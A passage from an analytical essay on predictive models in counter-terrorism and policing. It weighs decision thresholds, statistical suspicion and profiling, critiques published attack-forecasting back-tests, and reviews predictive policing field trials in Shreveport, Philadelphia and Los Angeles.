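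Yee proposes using models only to identify particular people whom the authorities already consider terrorists, for example by matching a face or analysing an intercepted call. Recognising Osama bin Laden does not require a general theory of terrorism. He argues against using models to find unknown terrorists or forecast attacks.

Using a model only to identify known individuals would avoid the problem of learning from a vague category, but officials would still have to make the disputed judgement when deciding whom to list. Few names on such a list are as uncontroversial as bin Laden's. In Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, staff of two campaign groups warn that automated exchange of watchlists could spread one government's abuse of terrorism laws to others. A journalist wrongly listed by one state would then count as a known individual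 in every state that received the list, and accurate face matching would not correct the error.

### Whether event forecasts escape these objections

Yee's case against forecasting attacks is weaker than his case against scoring people. A forecaster can avoid the disputed word "terrorism" by predicting, for example, explosions that kill someone in a public place, whatever the motive. Yee suggests that researchers might do better to treat terrorism as several different kinds of violence. Analysts who score people cannot avoid the problem as easily, because labels such as "member" or "supporter" describe allegiance and intent, which nobody can observe as directly as an explosion.

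Someone has to choose which violence to include in a forecast map. A map that includes insurgent bombings but leaves out killings by soldiers will direct protection to some villages and away from others. Forecasts for smaller areas are more like risk scores for individuals, because extra patrols on one street stop the people who live or pray there.

Police can also misread a forecast about an area as evidence about the people who live there. Suppose a district of 100,000 people has a 5% chance of an attack this month, and one resident would carry out any attack. The chance that a resident picked at random is the attacker is one in two million. The forecast may justify guarding the railway station, but it gives almost no reason to search a particular passenger.

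### How probable is probable enough

An agency that has to decide about a flagged person can make two mistakes. It can act against someone innocent, at a cost C_FP (the cost of a false positive), or it can leave an attacker alone, at a cost C_FN (the cost of a false negative). Let p be the probability that the person is an attacker. If the agency acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

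p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. The jurist William Blackstone had written in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10 ÷ 11, or 91%.

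In counter-terrorism, missing an attacker usually does more harm than wrongly intruding on an innocent person. If it is 1,000 times worse, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, that the person is an attacker. Among people who only just reach that threshold, the agency intrudes on roughly 1,000 innocent people for each actual attacker.

The threshold rises with the severity of the action. In the table below, all the losses are invented, and missing an attacker counts as a loss of 1,000 units.

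| Action | Cost to an innocent person | Probability needed | Innocent people per true case at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst opens a file | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Searches at every airport | 20 | 2% | 50 |
| A month's detention | 250 | 20% | 4 |
| A lethal strike | 1,000 | 50% | 1 |

In Taipale's example, about 1% of the people flagged were terrorists. By the table's figures, that would be enough to justify opening their files but not searching them at airports. If missing an attacker were only 50 times worse than opening a file, the threshold for opening one would be 2%, and the same model and data would not justify even that. No dataset contains the right ratio between these harms, so whoever sets the threshold is making a value choice.

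Legislators make the same choice when they word a legal standard. *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), a critique from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, notes that in 2006 the Netherlands lowered the threshold for using special investigative powers in terrorism cases from "reasonable suspicion" to "indications". Parliament attached no number to either phrase, but the change implies that it had become more willing to risk wrongful investigations to avoid missing attackers.

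The simple rule also assumes that acting against a real attacker always stops the attack. If opening a file on an attacker stops the attack only one time in ten, the benefit falls to a tenth and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. An action that never stops an attack is not justified at any probability. The probabilities must also be well calibrated for each person, because the average for a list can be above the threshold while people near the bottom are far below it.

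The rule also adds up harms without regard to who bears them. It treats one intrusion on each of 1,000 people across a country as equal to 1,000 intrusions on the residents of one neighbourhood. The second pattern can occur because a model tends to flag the same people repeatedly. A traveller's twentieth search may also be worse for him than the first, because by then he expects never to clear his name. The whole public gains whatever safety the searches bring, while a small group bears the harm. The officials who choose the ratio seldom belong to that group, and they are more likely to face an inquiry over an attack they missed than over a traveller they delayed.

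An agency could also limit how much any one person or community has to bear, but that limit would rest on a principle of fairness, which a comparison of total harms does not supply. The last row of the table shows a similar gap. It counts killing an innocent person as equal to missing an attacker, so it permits a strike when there is a 50% chance that the target is an attacker. Someone who objects could count the killing as 10,000 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 91%, or could say that an innocent person's life should not be weighed against other harms at all.

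### Suspicion and statistics

Many lawyers and philosophers hold that suspicion must rest on what a person has done, regardless of how the harms of acting and not acting compare. ICCT describes this as the traditional standard, under which reasonable grounds for suspicion depended on objective information about an individual and their behaviour.

A well-known example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) shows the appeal of this view. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, with no evidence except these numbers. The chance that he sneaked in is 50.1%, and a civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Most people think he should not have to pay, although they would accept the word of an eyewitness who was only 70% reliable.

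In 1986 Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that the attendance figures lack a causal connection to the man's conduct. If an eyewitness saw him climb the fence, his climbing helped to produce the testimony. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested a related test, calling evidence "sensitive" if it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. The witness would probably not have accused a man who paid, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same either way.

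Many models can pass this test because they use records of conduct. Someone who buys bomb ingredients for a plot would probably not have bought them otherwise, so a flag based on the purchase is sensitive to guilt. The man who sends money to parents in a war zone would send it whether or not he was a terrorist, so an agency can learn very little about him from the transfers. Religion, birthplace and family ties fail the test for the same reason. This distinction is more useful than a general ban on statistics, but to apply it, an agency has to know which features produced the flag.

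The reply is that all suspicion is probabilistic. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), argues that supposedly individual evidence rests on generalisations too. A court believes an eyewitness because people who see things in good light are usually right about them. A police officer who chases a man running from a burgled shop assumes that people who run from burgled shops were usually involved in the burglary. If a model's generalisations are more accurate than the officer's, it seems odd to prefer the officer's because they are informal.

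Schauer's argument shows that statistics can be evidence about an individual, but not that every accurate generalisation is a fair basis for every action. People can avoid suspicion based on their conduct by behaving differently, but they cannot change where they were born. Secret criteria weaken this protection, because travellers who do not know that buying tickets with cash arouses suspicion will not know to pay by card.

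The same dispute arises over group profiling. Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser defended some racial profiling in a 2004 paper, on the assumption that group membership is significantly correlated with certain crimes. They attributed much of the harm people feel to existing racism and less to the profiling itself. Annabelle Lever replied in 2005 that the two sources of harm cannot be fully separated, because profiling by the state reinforces the public association between a group and crime.

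Even a real correlation may be useless for predicting terrorism. Kathleen McKendrick calculates in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* that a male convert to Islam in Britain has less than a 0.03% chance of being convicted of terrorism, although converts are over-represented among convicted Islamist terrorists. That chance is below even the 0.1% threshold for opening a file, and a profile based on conversion would cover more than 3,000 innocent men for each terrorist. It would also miss more than 90% of the convicted terrorists, because they are not male converts.

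### Prediction as an alternative to blanket measures

McKendrick nevertheless argues that well-regulated prediction could protect rights better than the blunter methods states would otherwise use. Cheap storage and automated cameras have removed the practical limits on surveillance, and many places keep everyone's data by default. Accurate predictions would let an agency reserve intrusive measures for a few people. Software could also analyse records early and delete most of them, which McKendrick considers less intrusive than keeping them for a human to read.

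McKendrick adds that testers can measure a model's errors and compare them with those of other methods, so judgements of proportionality could rest partly on numbers. Her example is a model for choosing which airport passengers to search. If it halved the number of searches, the authorities could publish this to reassure people who suspected ethnic profiling. That figure alone should not reassure them, because the remaining searches might all fall on one group. She says elsewhere that evaluations must compare performance across subgroups, and the authorities would do better to publish those results.

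She would require agencies to validate a model before using it and retire it if it predicted too little. They could keep access to a type of data only as long as it improved the predictions. The early analysis would be fully automated, but a person who understood the model's limits would have to decide on any intervention and treat the output as "possibility, not proof".

The argument depends on prediction replacing the blunter measures. If an agency keeps everyone's data and also runs predictions on it, the total intrusion grows. McKendrick's own example of mission creep suggests this is the likelier outcome. New York's police built a network of 3,000 cameras and other sensors, justified largely as a counter-terrorism measure, but it became a general policing tool, and an appraisal found very few cases in which it had served its original purpose.

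The premise that software intrudes less than a human reader is also questionable. A person may lose little privacy if a program deletes their data within a second. But Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), who studied British security and police agencies, start from the possibility that automated processing raises its own privacy concerns, and they propose assessing intrusion across a system's whole life. McKendrick partly agrees, accepting that people may speak and associate less freely if they believe a machine may be reading everything, even when no human sees their messages. She also admits that developers would need historical data about the public to test a model, so the intrusion would begin before anyone knew whether the model worked.

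Her argument therefore holds when its conditions are met, but it supports few current pattern-based searches. An agency that cannot show how many attackers its model finds has not met her first condition, and she concedes that sufficient accuracy may be impossible.

ICCT is more concerned with what happens after the prediction. Many states can now impose curfews, residence orders or electronic monitoring on people who have committed no terrorist act. These measures resemble punishments but often operate outside the criminal courts and their safeguards. The law requires each measure to be necessary. When officials use a model to identify who is a threat, ICCT argues, they hand part of that judgement to the software. The model may widen the meaning of "threat" without anyone noticing, because even its designers may not understand how it reached its result. Yee's problem then returns in a practical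 form, because the working definition of terrorism is hidden inside the model.

Officials choose the cut-off and the measure that follows, so humans do more than ICCT's critique suggests when it limits their role to collecting training data and choosing a learning method. With RADAR-iTE, a German police tool that ICCT uses as an example, caseworkers answer a fixed set of questions about a person already known to them, and set rules, rather than a learned model, turn the answers into a risk level. Caseworkers can see what each answer contributed, so a tool like this avoids much of the "black box" problem, though a high rating can still lead to wiretapping or preventive detention.

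ICCT's point about challenging a decision is harder to answer. To contest a measure, a person needs to know the facts behind it. He can show that he was abroad on the day of an alleged meeting, but he cannot rebut a score that combines hundreds of variables in a way nobody can explain. McKendrick would publish figures on how well models perform, which could help a parliament decide whether to allow a programme. They would not help an innocent man under a residence order, because they would tell him only how often the model is right in general. McKendrick also requires a human to make the decision. This would protect the man if the official had evidence of his conduct apart from the score and could tell him enough about it for him to answer.

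## Tests of forecasting models on past attacks

Event forecasts are easier to test than person scores, because public databases list when and where past attacks happened. In a back-test, researchers train a model on some of these records and check its forecasts against the rest. Most published tests use the Global Terrorism Database, so they rely on its disputed definition of terrorism. Many also use measures that produce impressive-looking scores when attacks are rare and happen mostly in the same places.

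### Maps of dangerous places

In *Understanding the dynamics of terrorism events with multiple-discipline datasets and machine learning*, Ding, Ge and colleagues (2017) reported that 96.6% of the attacks in 2015 fell in areas that their best model marked as high-risk on a world map. They divided the world into cells of 0.1 degrees, about 11 kilometres across at the equator, and described each cell with 12 factors, such as population density, night-time lights, rainfall and distance to a navigable river. For training, a cell counted as high-risk if an attack had caused casualties there between 1970 and 2014. The model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each case, and they trained it to tell these cells from others.

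This figure is the model's recall, which is a poor measure of a map on its own because a map that marked every inhabited place on Earth as high-risk would score close to 100%. Ding and colleagues do not report how much of the world their map marked as high-risk, or how many of the marked cells had no attacks. They do report that the attacks in Nice, Brussels, Orlando, Würzburg and Munich, which happened while they were working, were all in high-risk areas. But they list western Europe among the main high-risk zones, so four of those five attacks were not difficult to place.

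The land between the map's northern and southern limits contains more than a million cells of this size, and fewer than 8,000 of them had seen an attack with casualties. As a rough estimate, if the model wrongly marked only 5% of the others as high-risk, the map would include over 50,000 false alarms. The researchers trained and tested the model on equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk cells, so their test scores do not reflect how rare high-risk cells are.

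The map's high-risk areas contained 11,632 of the 2015 attacks, but only 2,037 of these were in places with no recorded attack since 1970. A planner could have marked the locations of the other four-fifths from a list of past attacks. The 2,037 are more informative, but their value depends on how many similar places the map marked as high-risk where no attack happened. Ding and colleagues also report success rates of 96.0% for 2013 and 94.7% for 2014. The training data ran to 2014, so these were not tests on unseen years unless they retrained the model on earlier data.

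A newer study shows how much a result can depend on the choice of held-out data. Abewardhana, Lakmali and Genovese (2026), in *Spatial intensity modelling of ISIS-related attacks using random forest regression*, used about 8,000 Islamic State attacks from 2012 to 2019. For each attack, the model estimated the number of attacks in the same map cell over the whole period, relative to the 236 in the busiest cell. R², the share of the variation between cases that a model explains, was 0.84 when the researchers held out a random fifth of the attacks. However, attacks in the same cell share the same answer, so the training data already contained the answer for many of the test attacks. When the researchers held out whole areas instead, R² fell to 0.69.

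Even the lower figure does not measure how well the model forecasts attacks. The model's target includes attacks from every year up to 2019, and the data include no places without attacks, so the model could not raise a false alarm. Abewardhana and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and warn against using the model to predict future attacks.

### Forecasting a week ahead

In *Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide*, Python, Bender and colleagues (2021) modelled attacks by place and week. They divided the inhabited areas of countries with recorded attacks into 26,551 cells, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and followed them for 795 weeks from 2002 to 2016, which gave about 21 million combinations of cell and week. They built separate models for 13 regions of the world, using 34 variables. Twenty described features of a place, such as its roads, wealth and terrain,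 and 14 described recent attacks there or nearby. They then tested the models on weeks between 2012 and 2016 that the models had not trained on.

The best models had an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the region. But about 99.8% of the cases had no attack, and Python and colleagues say AUROC is unsuitable for judging precision in such data, so they also measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average precision as the cut-off falls and the model detects more of the attacks. Random guessing would score the share of cases with an attack, and a perfect model would score 100%.

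The best models had an average precision between 17% and 51% in the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, where attacks were common. In North America, Central America, Central Asia, East Asia and Australasia, it was between 0.2% and 2.0%. Only 0.022% of cases in Central Asia had an attack. The best model there did about 63 times better than chance, but its average precision was still about 1.4%, or roughly 70 false alarms for each correct one. Taipale's critics described this problem with scores for individual people, and it also arises when models forecast attacks by place.

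Python and colleagues also found that every model's probabilities were poor in the regions with the fewest attacks. They measured this with the Brier skill score, which is based on the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome. They claim accurate forecasts only for regions that already suffer a relatively large number of attacks, and their results support this claim. *Interpretable machine learning predicts terrorism worldwide* (2021), an article from Python's institution, Zhejiang University, reports his view that it is "virtually impossible" to predict "black swan events", which happen only once in a very long time.

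### A good score with no forecast in it

A model may achieve a high AUROC only by identifying which places are more dangerous. Krieg, Smith and colleagues (2022) make this criticism of Python's study in *Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data*. They use a deliberately useless model that predicts an attack every day in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, and never predicts one anywhere else. Those five states had the most attacks, so the model does well when researchers pool all the states and days. But its prediction for each state never changes, so a planner in New York cannot use it to judge whether tomorrow is more dangerous than today. When researchers test each state separately, its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

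Krieg and colleagues give the useless model's pooled AUROC as 0.733, but this appears to be a mistake. Their data cover 50 states and Washington, D.C., over 1,413 days, which makes 72,063 combinations of state and day. Attacks happened on 208 of these, 97 of them in the five states, so the model's recall is 97 ÷ 208, or 0.466. It also flags 6,968 quiet days, which is a false positive rate of 0.097. For a model with only two outputs, the AUROC is

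(1 + recall − false positive rate) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.466 − 0.097) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.68

The formula gives the published 0.733 if the false positive rate is zero, as though the model had flagged only the 97 days with attacks. The corrected value of 0.68 weakens the example slightly, but the argument holds because the model still scores far above 0.5 even though it has no information about timing. Its precision is 97 ÷ 7,065, or 1.4%.

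The same effect probably raises the scores in Python's study, because each regional score pools thousands of cells. The most important variable was the time since a cell's last attack. The next most important were population density, night-time lights, roads, economic output and travel time to a large city, which change little from week to week. The full models did beat simpler ones that used only past attacks, but the extra variables may have helped by identifying dangerous places more accurately, without improving the forecast of when an attack would come.

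### One state, one day

Krieg and colleagues avoided the problem by testing each state separately. Their models predicted whether an attack would happen in a given state on a given day between February 2015 and December 2018. The inputs were 862 daily measures of news coverage, such as how many reports about the state mentioned a certain theme and how positive or negative they were. The best model overall, a random forest, averaged each measure over as many as 14 previous days.

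| State | Days with attacks | AUROC of the best overall model |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 24 | 0.685 |
| California | 24 | 0.466 |
| Texas | 18 | 0.682 |
| Florida | 17 | 0.685 |
| Washington | 14 | 0.667 |

The news data seem to contain some information about when attacks happen, but the results are less reliable than they look. California had as many attack days as New York, but the model did no better than guessing there. A different type of model scored 0.714 in California and failed in the other four states. When researchers try many models on so few attacks, some will do well by luck.

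The paper reports that the successful results would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. That calculation treats ten repeated runs on the same attacks as separate evidence. For New York's true score, a standard approximation based on 24 attack days and 1,389 days without attacks gives a 95% range of about 0.57 to 0.80. The model therefore probably did better than guessing in New York, but how much better is uncertain.

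The testing method may also have raised the model's scores. Krieg and colleagues split the days into five blocks and tested the model on each block after training it on the other four, so in most tests it learned partly from events that came later. If the blocks ran in date order, as an example in the paper implies, only the test on the last block resembled real forecasting. In New York the model scored 0.726 on the first block and 0.615 on the last. Each block had only about five attack days, so the drop may be due to chance, but it is a reason to expect lower scores in real use.

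In the eight states with five to seven attack days, the model did no better than guessing. Adding data from similar states did not solve the problem. For New York, adding California's data lowered the score by 0.232. Forecasting over several days instead of one also usually made the results worse.

### What New York's score means in practice

Krieg and colleagues report only AUROC for their own models, so the number of false alarms must be estimated. This illustration assumes that the model's scores for quiet days follow a bell curve and its scores for attack days follow the same curve shifted upwards. An AUROC of 0.685 then corresponds to a shift of 0.68 standard deviations, so the two curves overlap heavily. The cut-off score determines how many of New York's 24 attack days the model catches and how many of the 1,389 quiet days it flags.

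| Attack days caught | False alarms | Total days on alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 | 99 | 5.1% |
| 12 | 344 | 356 | 3.4% |
| 15 | 498 | 513 | 2.9% |
| 22 | 1,054 | 1,076 | 2.0% |

To catch 15 of the attack days, the authorities would have to put the state on alert for 513 days, more than a third of the period, with about 500 false alarms. Attacks would occur on about 3% of the alert days, compared with 1.7% of all days. Choosing the same number of days at random would catch about nine attack days, so using the model would catch about six more in nearly four years.

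The alerts would also cover the whole state without naming a town or target, and most of the attacks would be minor. Across the country, only 19% of the attacks in the data killed anyone. If New York was typical, four or five of its 24 attack days involved a death.

On the same assumptions, the AUROC would have to rise to about 0.97 for the model to still catch 15 attack days with half of its alerts correct. By contrast, a model that never predicted an attack in New York would be right on 98.3% of days.

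### Forecasting numbers and targets

Attacks are easier to forecast when an organised group carries out many of them than when the attackers are unconnected, because a group's campaign has a pattern that a model can learn. The database records 2,466 attacks in Iraq in 2017, of which Islamic State carried out 1,154. It records 65 in the United States that year, of which known organisations carried out only five.

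One way to represent that rhythm is a self-exciting process, in which every attack temporarily raises the chance of another. Wang, Wang and Li (2023), in *Modeling Terror Attacks with Self-Exciting Point Processes*, fitted such models to data from the United States, Turkey and the Philippines. The expected rate of attacks at any time is

rate = background rate + the sum of the remaining effects of earlier attacks

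In a monthly model for the United States, the effect of an attack fell to about 37% of its initial size after 2.7 months. This kind of model can anticipate a run of attacks once it has begun, but it treats the first attack as part of the background. Wang and colleagues trained their model on data up to 2017 and tested it only on 2018, which leaves one yearly total per country to check, too little to show whether the method works reliably.

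*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Adegoke, 2025) used a neural network to forecast the number of attacks in each of 12 world regions one week ahead, based on the previous 30 weeks of data. Its typical error was 6.38 attacks, compared with 9.19 for a rival network, by a measure that gives large errors extra weight. For scale, the world had about 14,800 attacks in 2015, an average of 24 per region per week. The forecast might help an international agency plan its budget, but a police force could not use it to decide which city to protect. The data end in 2016, so the test does not show how the model would perform on attacks in the 2020s.

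In *Learning future terrorist targets through temporal meta-graphs*, Campedelli, Bartulovic and Carley (2021) predicted which types of target, such as police or private citizens, terrorists would favour over the next two days in Afghanistan and Iraq. They tested their models on roughly the last 22 months of data, a method closer to real use than Krieg's. The best models correctly predicted at least one of the two most prominent target types about 93% of the time in both countries. When the researchers gave half marks for predicting only one of the two, the best scores were 69% in Afghanistan and 58% in Iraq.

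The 93% is less impressive than it sounds because a few target types dominate both wars. Campedelli and colleagues' models did far better than a rule that predicts the next two days will repeat the last two. A tougher comparison would be a rule that always predicts the two most common types. The models predicted the most common types too often, which suggests that such a rule might have done quite well. The forecasts also leave out location, so a government could learn from them that police stations were at risk, but not which ones.

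### Lessons from forecasting wars

Researchers who forecast armed conflict have more data and more experience of testing than those who forecast terrorism. The two subjects overlap, but conflict researchers mostly count deaths in fighting that involves a government. These deaths are still rare in any one place. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 cells and finds deaths in fewer than 0.4% of them in an average month.

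One group of researchers concludes from earlier studies that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. The most useful information is usually a place's history of conflict, which shows where violence has already happened. The group's own model assigns probabilities to a range of possible death tolls instead of predicting a single number. They tested it on each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data available three months before the year began. It beat simple methods based on past conflict in almost every comparison, but by very small margins.

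Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the small margins hide real improvements. Almost every cell has no deaths in almost every month, so any sensible forecast gets most cases right and the scores differ little. Their simulations support this explanation. When they ranked methods country by country, their model did clearly better in countries with violence in the test year, while the simple methods did better in peaceful ones. The result for violent countries matters more to planners, although nobody knows beforehand which peaceful country will become violent.

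Forecasts can also spread the danger over too wide an area. Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, gives an example from the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS, a leading conflict forecasting system, predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, but only seven cells had that many, so at least 12 of the predictions were false alarms. Schincariol's own method, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts, predicted eight such cells. He chose the example to illustrate his method, so it doesn't show how often forecasts make this error.

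Conflict researchers have also found a way to prevent forecasters from adjusting their models to known results. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest in which teams had to publish their forecasts before the test period began. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that in an earlier contest, all the teams' forecasts combined performed significantly better than the average entry. Terrorism researchers could also publish their forecasts in advance, which would provide much stronger evidence than another back-test, although a government that acted on the published forecasts could change the outcome.

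### Calibration and language models

A planner deciding whether to act needs to know the probability of an attack, and several of these models cannot supply it without correction. Ding trained on equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk cells. Krieg trained the main model on real attack days plus enough artificial ones to match the number of quiet days. Xue, Schincariol and colleagues discarded many quiet days to balance their data in *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events* (2025), which forecasts daily violence to help aid agencies prepare for refugees. Balancing the data helps a model learn what distinguishes the rare cases, but it also makes the model overestimate how likely attacks are.

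In New York there were 58 quiet days for each attack day. Suppose a model trained on a balanced version of these data puts the chance of an attack tomorrow at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. To correct for the balancing, the planner has to divide the odds by 58, which gives odds of 4 to 58, or a probability of about 6%. Someone who took the 80% literally would overestimate the probability more than twelvefold, an error that AUROC does not measure.

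Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce a probability for almost any event when asked. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tests whether they can forecast the direction of violence and the number of deaths. It compares models relying only on their training with models also given recent information. The recent information improved the estimates of deaths and some overall measures of accuracy, especially in monthly forecasts.

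Back-tests are harder to trust with language models than with the other methods. If a model's training data included news reports of an attack, its "forecast" of that attack may draw on those reports. Researchers therefore have to test the model on events that happened after its training ended, or have it forecast future events and wait for the outcomes.

Live tournaments test forecasts of events that have not happened yet. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to the news agency AFP. This is strong evidence that AI systems can forecast world events in general. It does not show that their probabilities are reliable for rare attacks, because testing that would take a huge number of questions about unlikely events.

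Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 possible attacks a 1% chance. About two should happen if the forecasts are right, and about four if the true chance is 2%. But even if the true chance is 1%, four or more would happen by luck about one time in seven, so 200 forecasts are too few to distinguish the two rates reliably. With 2,000 forecasts, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, and the difference would be clear.

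Contests that score all their questions together barely penalize overestimates of the chance of an attack. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. On New York's data, a forecast of 1.7% every day would score 0.0167, and a forecast of 5% every day would score 0.0178. The second forecast exaggerates the danger about threefold, but its score is only about 0.001 worse. For an event with an even chance of happening, the best possible expected score is 0.25. A system could therefore win a tournament by forecasting elections and prices well, even if its probabilities for attacks were several times too high.

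### What the papers say about errors and misuse

The studies of terrorism include little discussion of what happens when their forecasts are wrong, and Python and colleagues discuss it most fully. They think policymakers should generally avoid missing attacks, because an attack may cost more than preventing it, but they warn that reducing misses even slightly would produce many more false alarms. They leave the choice of cut-off to analysts, who would need to consider local resources and strategy. They add that terrorists may move their attacks to less protected places, though they think this would at least make attacking harder.

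Campedelli and colleagues point out that predicting an attack on a quiet day wastes resources, and they penalise their models for doing so. Abewardhana and colleagues chose one of their measures on the assumption that underestimating a risk is worse than raising a false alarm, but they do not estimate the consequences of either. Krieg and Ding discuss neither the consequences of errors nor possible misuse, although both present their work as a contribution to preventing terrorism.

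Adegoke is the only one of these researchers to address misuse directly. He uses weekly totals, identifies no perpetrators, and says nobody should use the model in operations without expert oversight. He also warns that Western media report attacks in some regions more fully than in others, and that patterns from 2016 may be out of date. These precautions are sensible, but a regional count is unlikely to harm any particular person. A daily alert for a city would need them more, since officers might respond by stopping and searching residents.

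In the New York illustration, there are about 33 false alarms for each attack day caught, so alerts are worthwhile only if missing an attack does more than 33 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio must be higher if alerts do not always prevent the attack. Posting extra guards at a few stations might meet that standard, but hundreds of days of street searches would be much harder to justify.

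## What predictive policing has shown

A back-test can show how well a model would have forecast past attacks, but not whether acting on the forecasts would have prevented any. Police forces have tried to answer that question for predictive policing, which uses forecasts to prevent burglary, car theft and other common crimes. Most of their systems map where crime is likely, and a few score individuals.

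### Trials of crime maps

RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) describes the first published randomised trial of predictive policing, which took place in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Police analysts divided districts into cells about 120 metres across and estimated each cell's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month. Their maps showed cells above 40% in orange and cells above 60% in red. Three districts, chosen at random from matched pairs, received these maps, while the other three used ordinary maps of recent crime clusters. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial compared two ways of choosing where to send them.

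RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictive maps. The trial covered only six districts, so it could have detected only a large effect, and the police did not carry out the plan consistently. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy, and the hours officers spent on the project fell by more than 60% between the first month and the last.

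Over the first four months, property crime in two of the three districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference (one that chance alone would rarely produce). But these two districts shared a command that put far more effort into the project. It picked officers who wanted to take part, freed their cars from routine calls and had them question neighbours after a burglary. Nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the maps and how much from the extra work. In the last three months, when the effort had faded, crime rose relative to the comparison districts, though not significantly.

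The predicted hot spots moved so little that the analysts soon ran the model monthly instead of weekly. A map that hardly changes mainly identifies places with a long record of crime, which an ordinary crime map also shows. RAND doubted that police needed the predictive one.

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared ways for police to act on crime forecasts. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In one group, supervisors told officers at roll call where the software expected crime. A second group also sent a marked police car to those places, and a third sent an unmarked one. The fourth group carried on as usual. For each eight-hour shift, the software picked three areas per district, each about the size of a city block. One three-month phase covered property crime and another covered violence.

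With marked cars, property crime in and around the chosen cells was 31% lower than the model estimated it would have been without them, but this figure was very uncertain, with a 95% range from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. The other two approaches did not reduce property crime, and none of the three showed a benefit against violence. Ratcliffe's *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a summary on his website, puts the 31% reduction at about three crimes per district over three months. He thinks the marked cars probably did work. He may be right, but no group sent marked cars to places chosen without the software, so even a real reduction might be due to the cars and not the forecast.

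The software itself did somewhat better than chance. In the districts where policing carried on as usual, the cells it chose and their surroundings covered about 7% of the area and contained 14% of the property crimes. It would probably have done better if the experiment had not required three cells in every district, however quiet. On about 40% of the days in these districts, there was no property crime to predict during the shift.

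### The 7.4% from Los Angeles

The best-known result in the field is more favourable. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* that patrols guided by an algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4% in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. The algorithm was a self-exciting process, like the one Wang and colleagues fitted to terrorist attacks, but with a separate rate for each small area.

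Every day, the algorithm and a crime analyst both produced a map for each shift, marking 20 boxes, each 150 metres square. A random draw decided which map the officers received. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers were to spend their free time on shift in the boxes. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. It ran for a total of 510 days, counting each division's days separately.

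The algorithm was clearly better than the analysts at choosing places. Its boxes contained 4.2% of the crimes on the days when officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes. It also beat an analyst in two districts of Kent, England, capturing 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, compared with the analyst's 6.8% and 4.0%. Officers in Kent received neither map, so patrols could not have affected the result.

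Most of the boxes were still false alarms, so the base-rate problem applies even to crimes that happen every day. On the algorithm's days, the three Los Angeles divisions received roughly 8,700 boxes, and 81 crimes fell inside them, so fewer than one box in 100 had a crime. About one in 200 of the analysts' boxes did. Patrols may have lowered these rates by preventing some crimes, but in one division Mohler and colleagues also checked the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map, and only about 1% of them had a crime.

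The 7.4% does not compare the algorithm with the analysts. Mohler and colleagues estimated how daily crime in a division varied with the number of minutes that officers spent in the boxes:

crimes per day = average without patrols − (effect per minute × minutes in the boxes)

| Map in use | Estimated fall in crimes per 1,000 minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Analyst's | 0.47 | 0.51 |

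The standard error shows how far chance is likely to move an estimate. At the average level of patrol, the estimate in the first row amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would have had about 58 if nobody had patrolled the boxes, a reduction of 7.4%. The two rows differ by 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the trial cannot show that the algorithm's map prevented more crime than the analyst's.

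A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days when officers used the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days when they used the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 crimes with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's.

Even the effect of patrols is uncertain, because the time officers spent in the boxes was not randomised. Officers went there when they had time, and they had less time on days with many calls. Busy days would therefore have more crime and less patrolling even if patrols prevented no crime. Mohler and colleagues infer from the length of officers' stops that new calls determined how much time was available.

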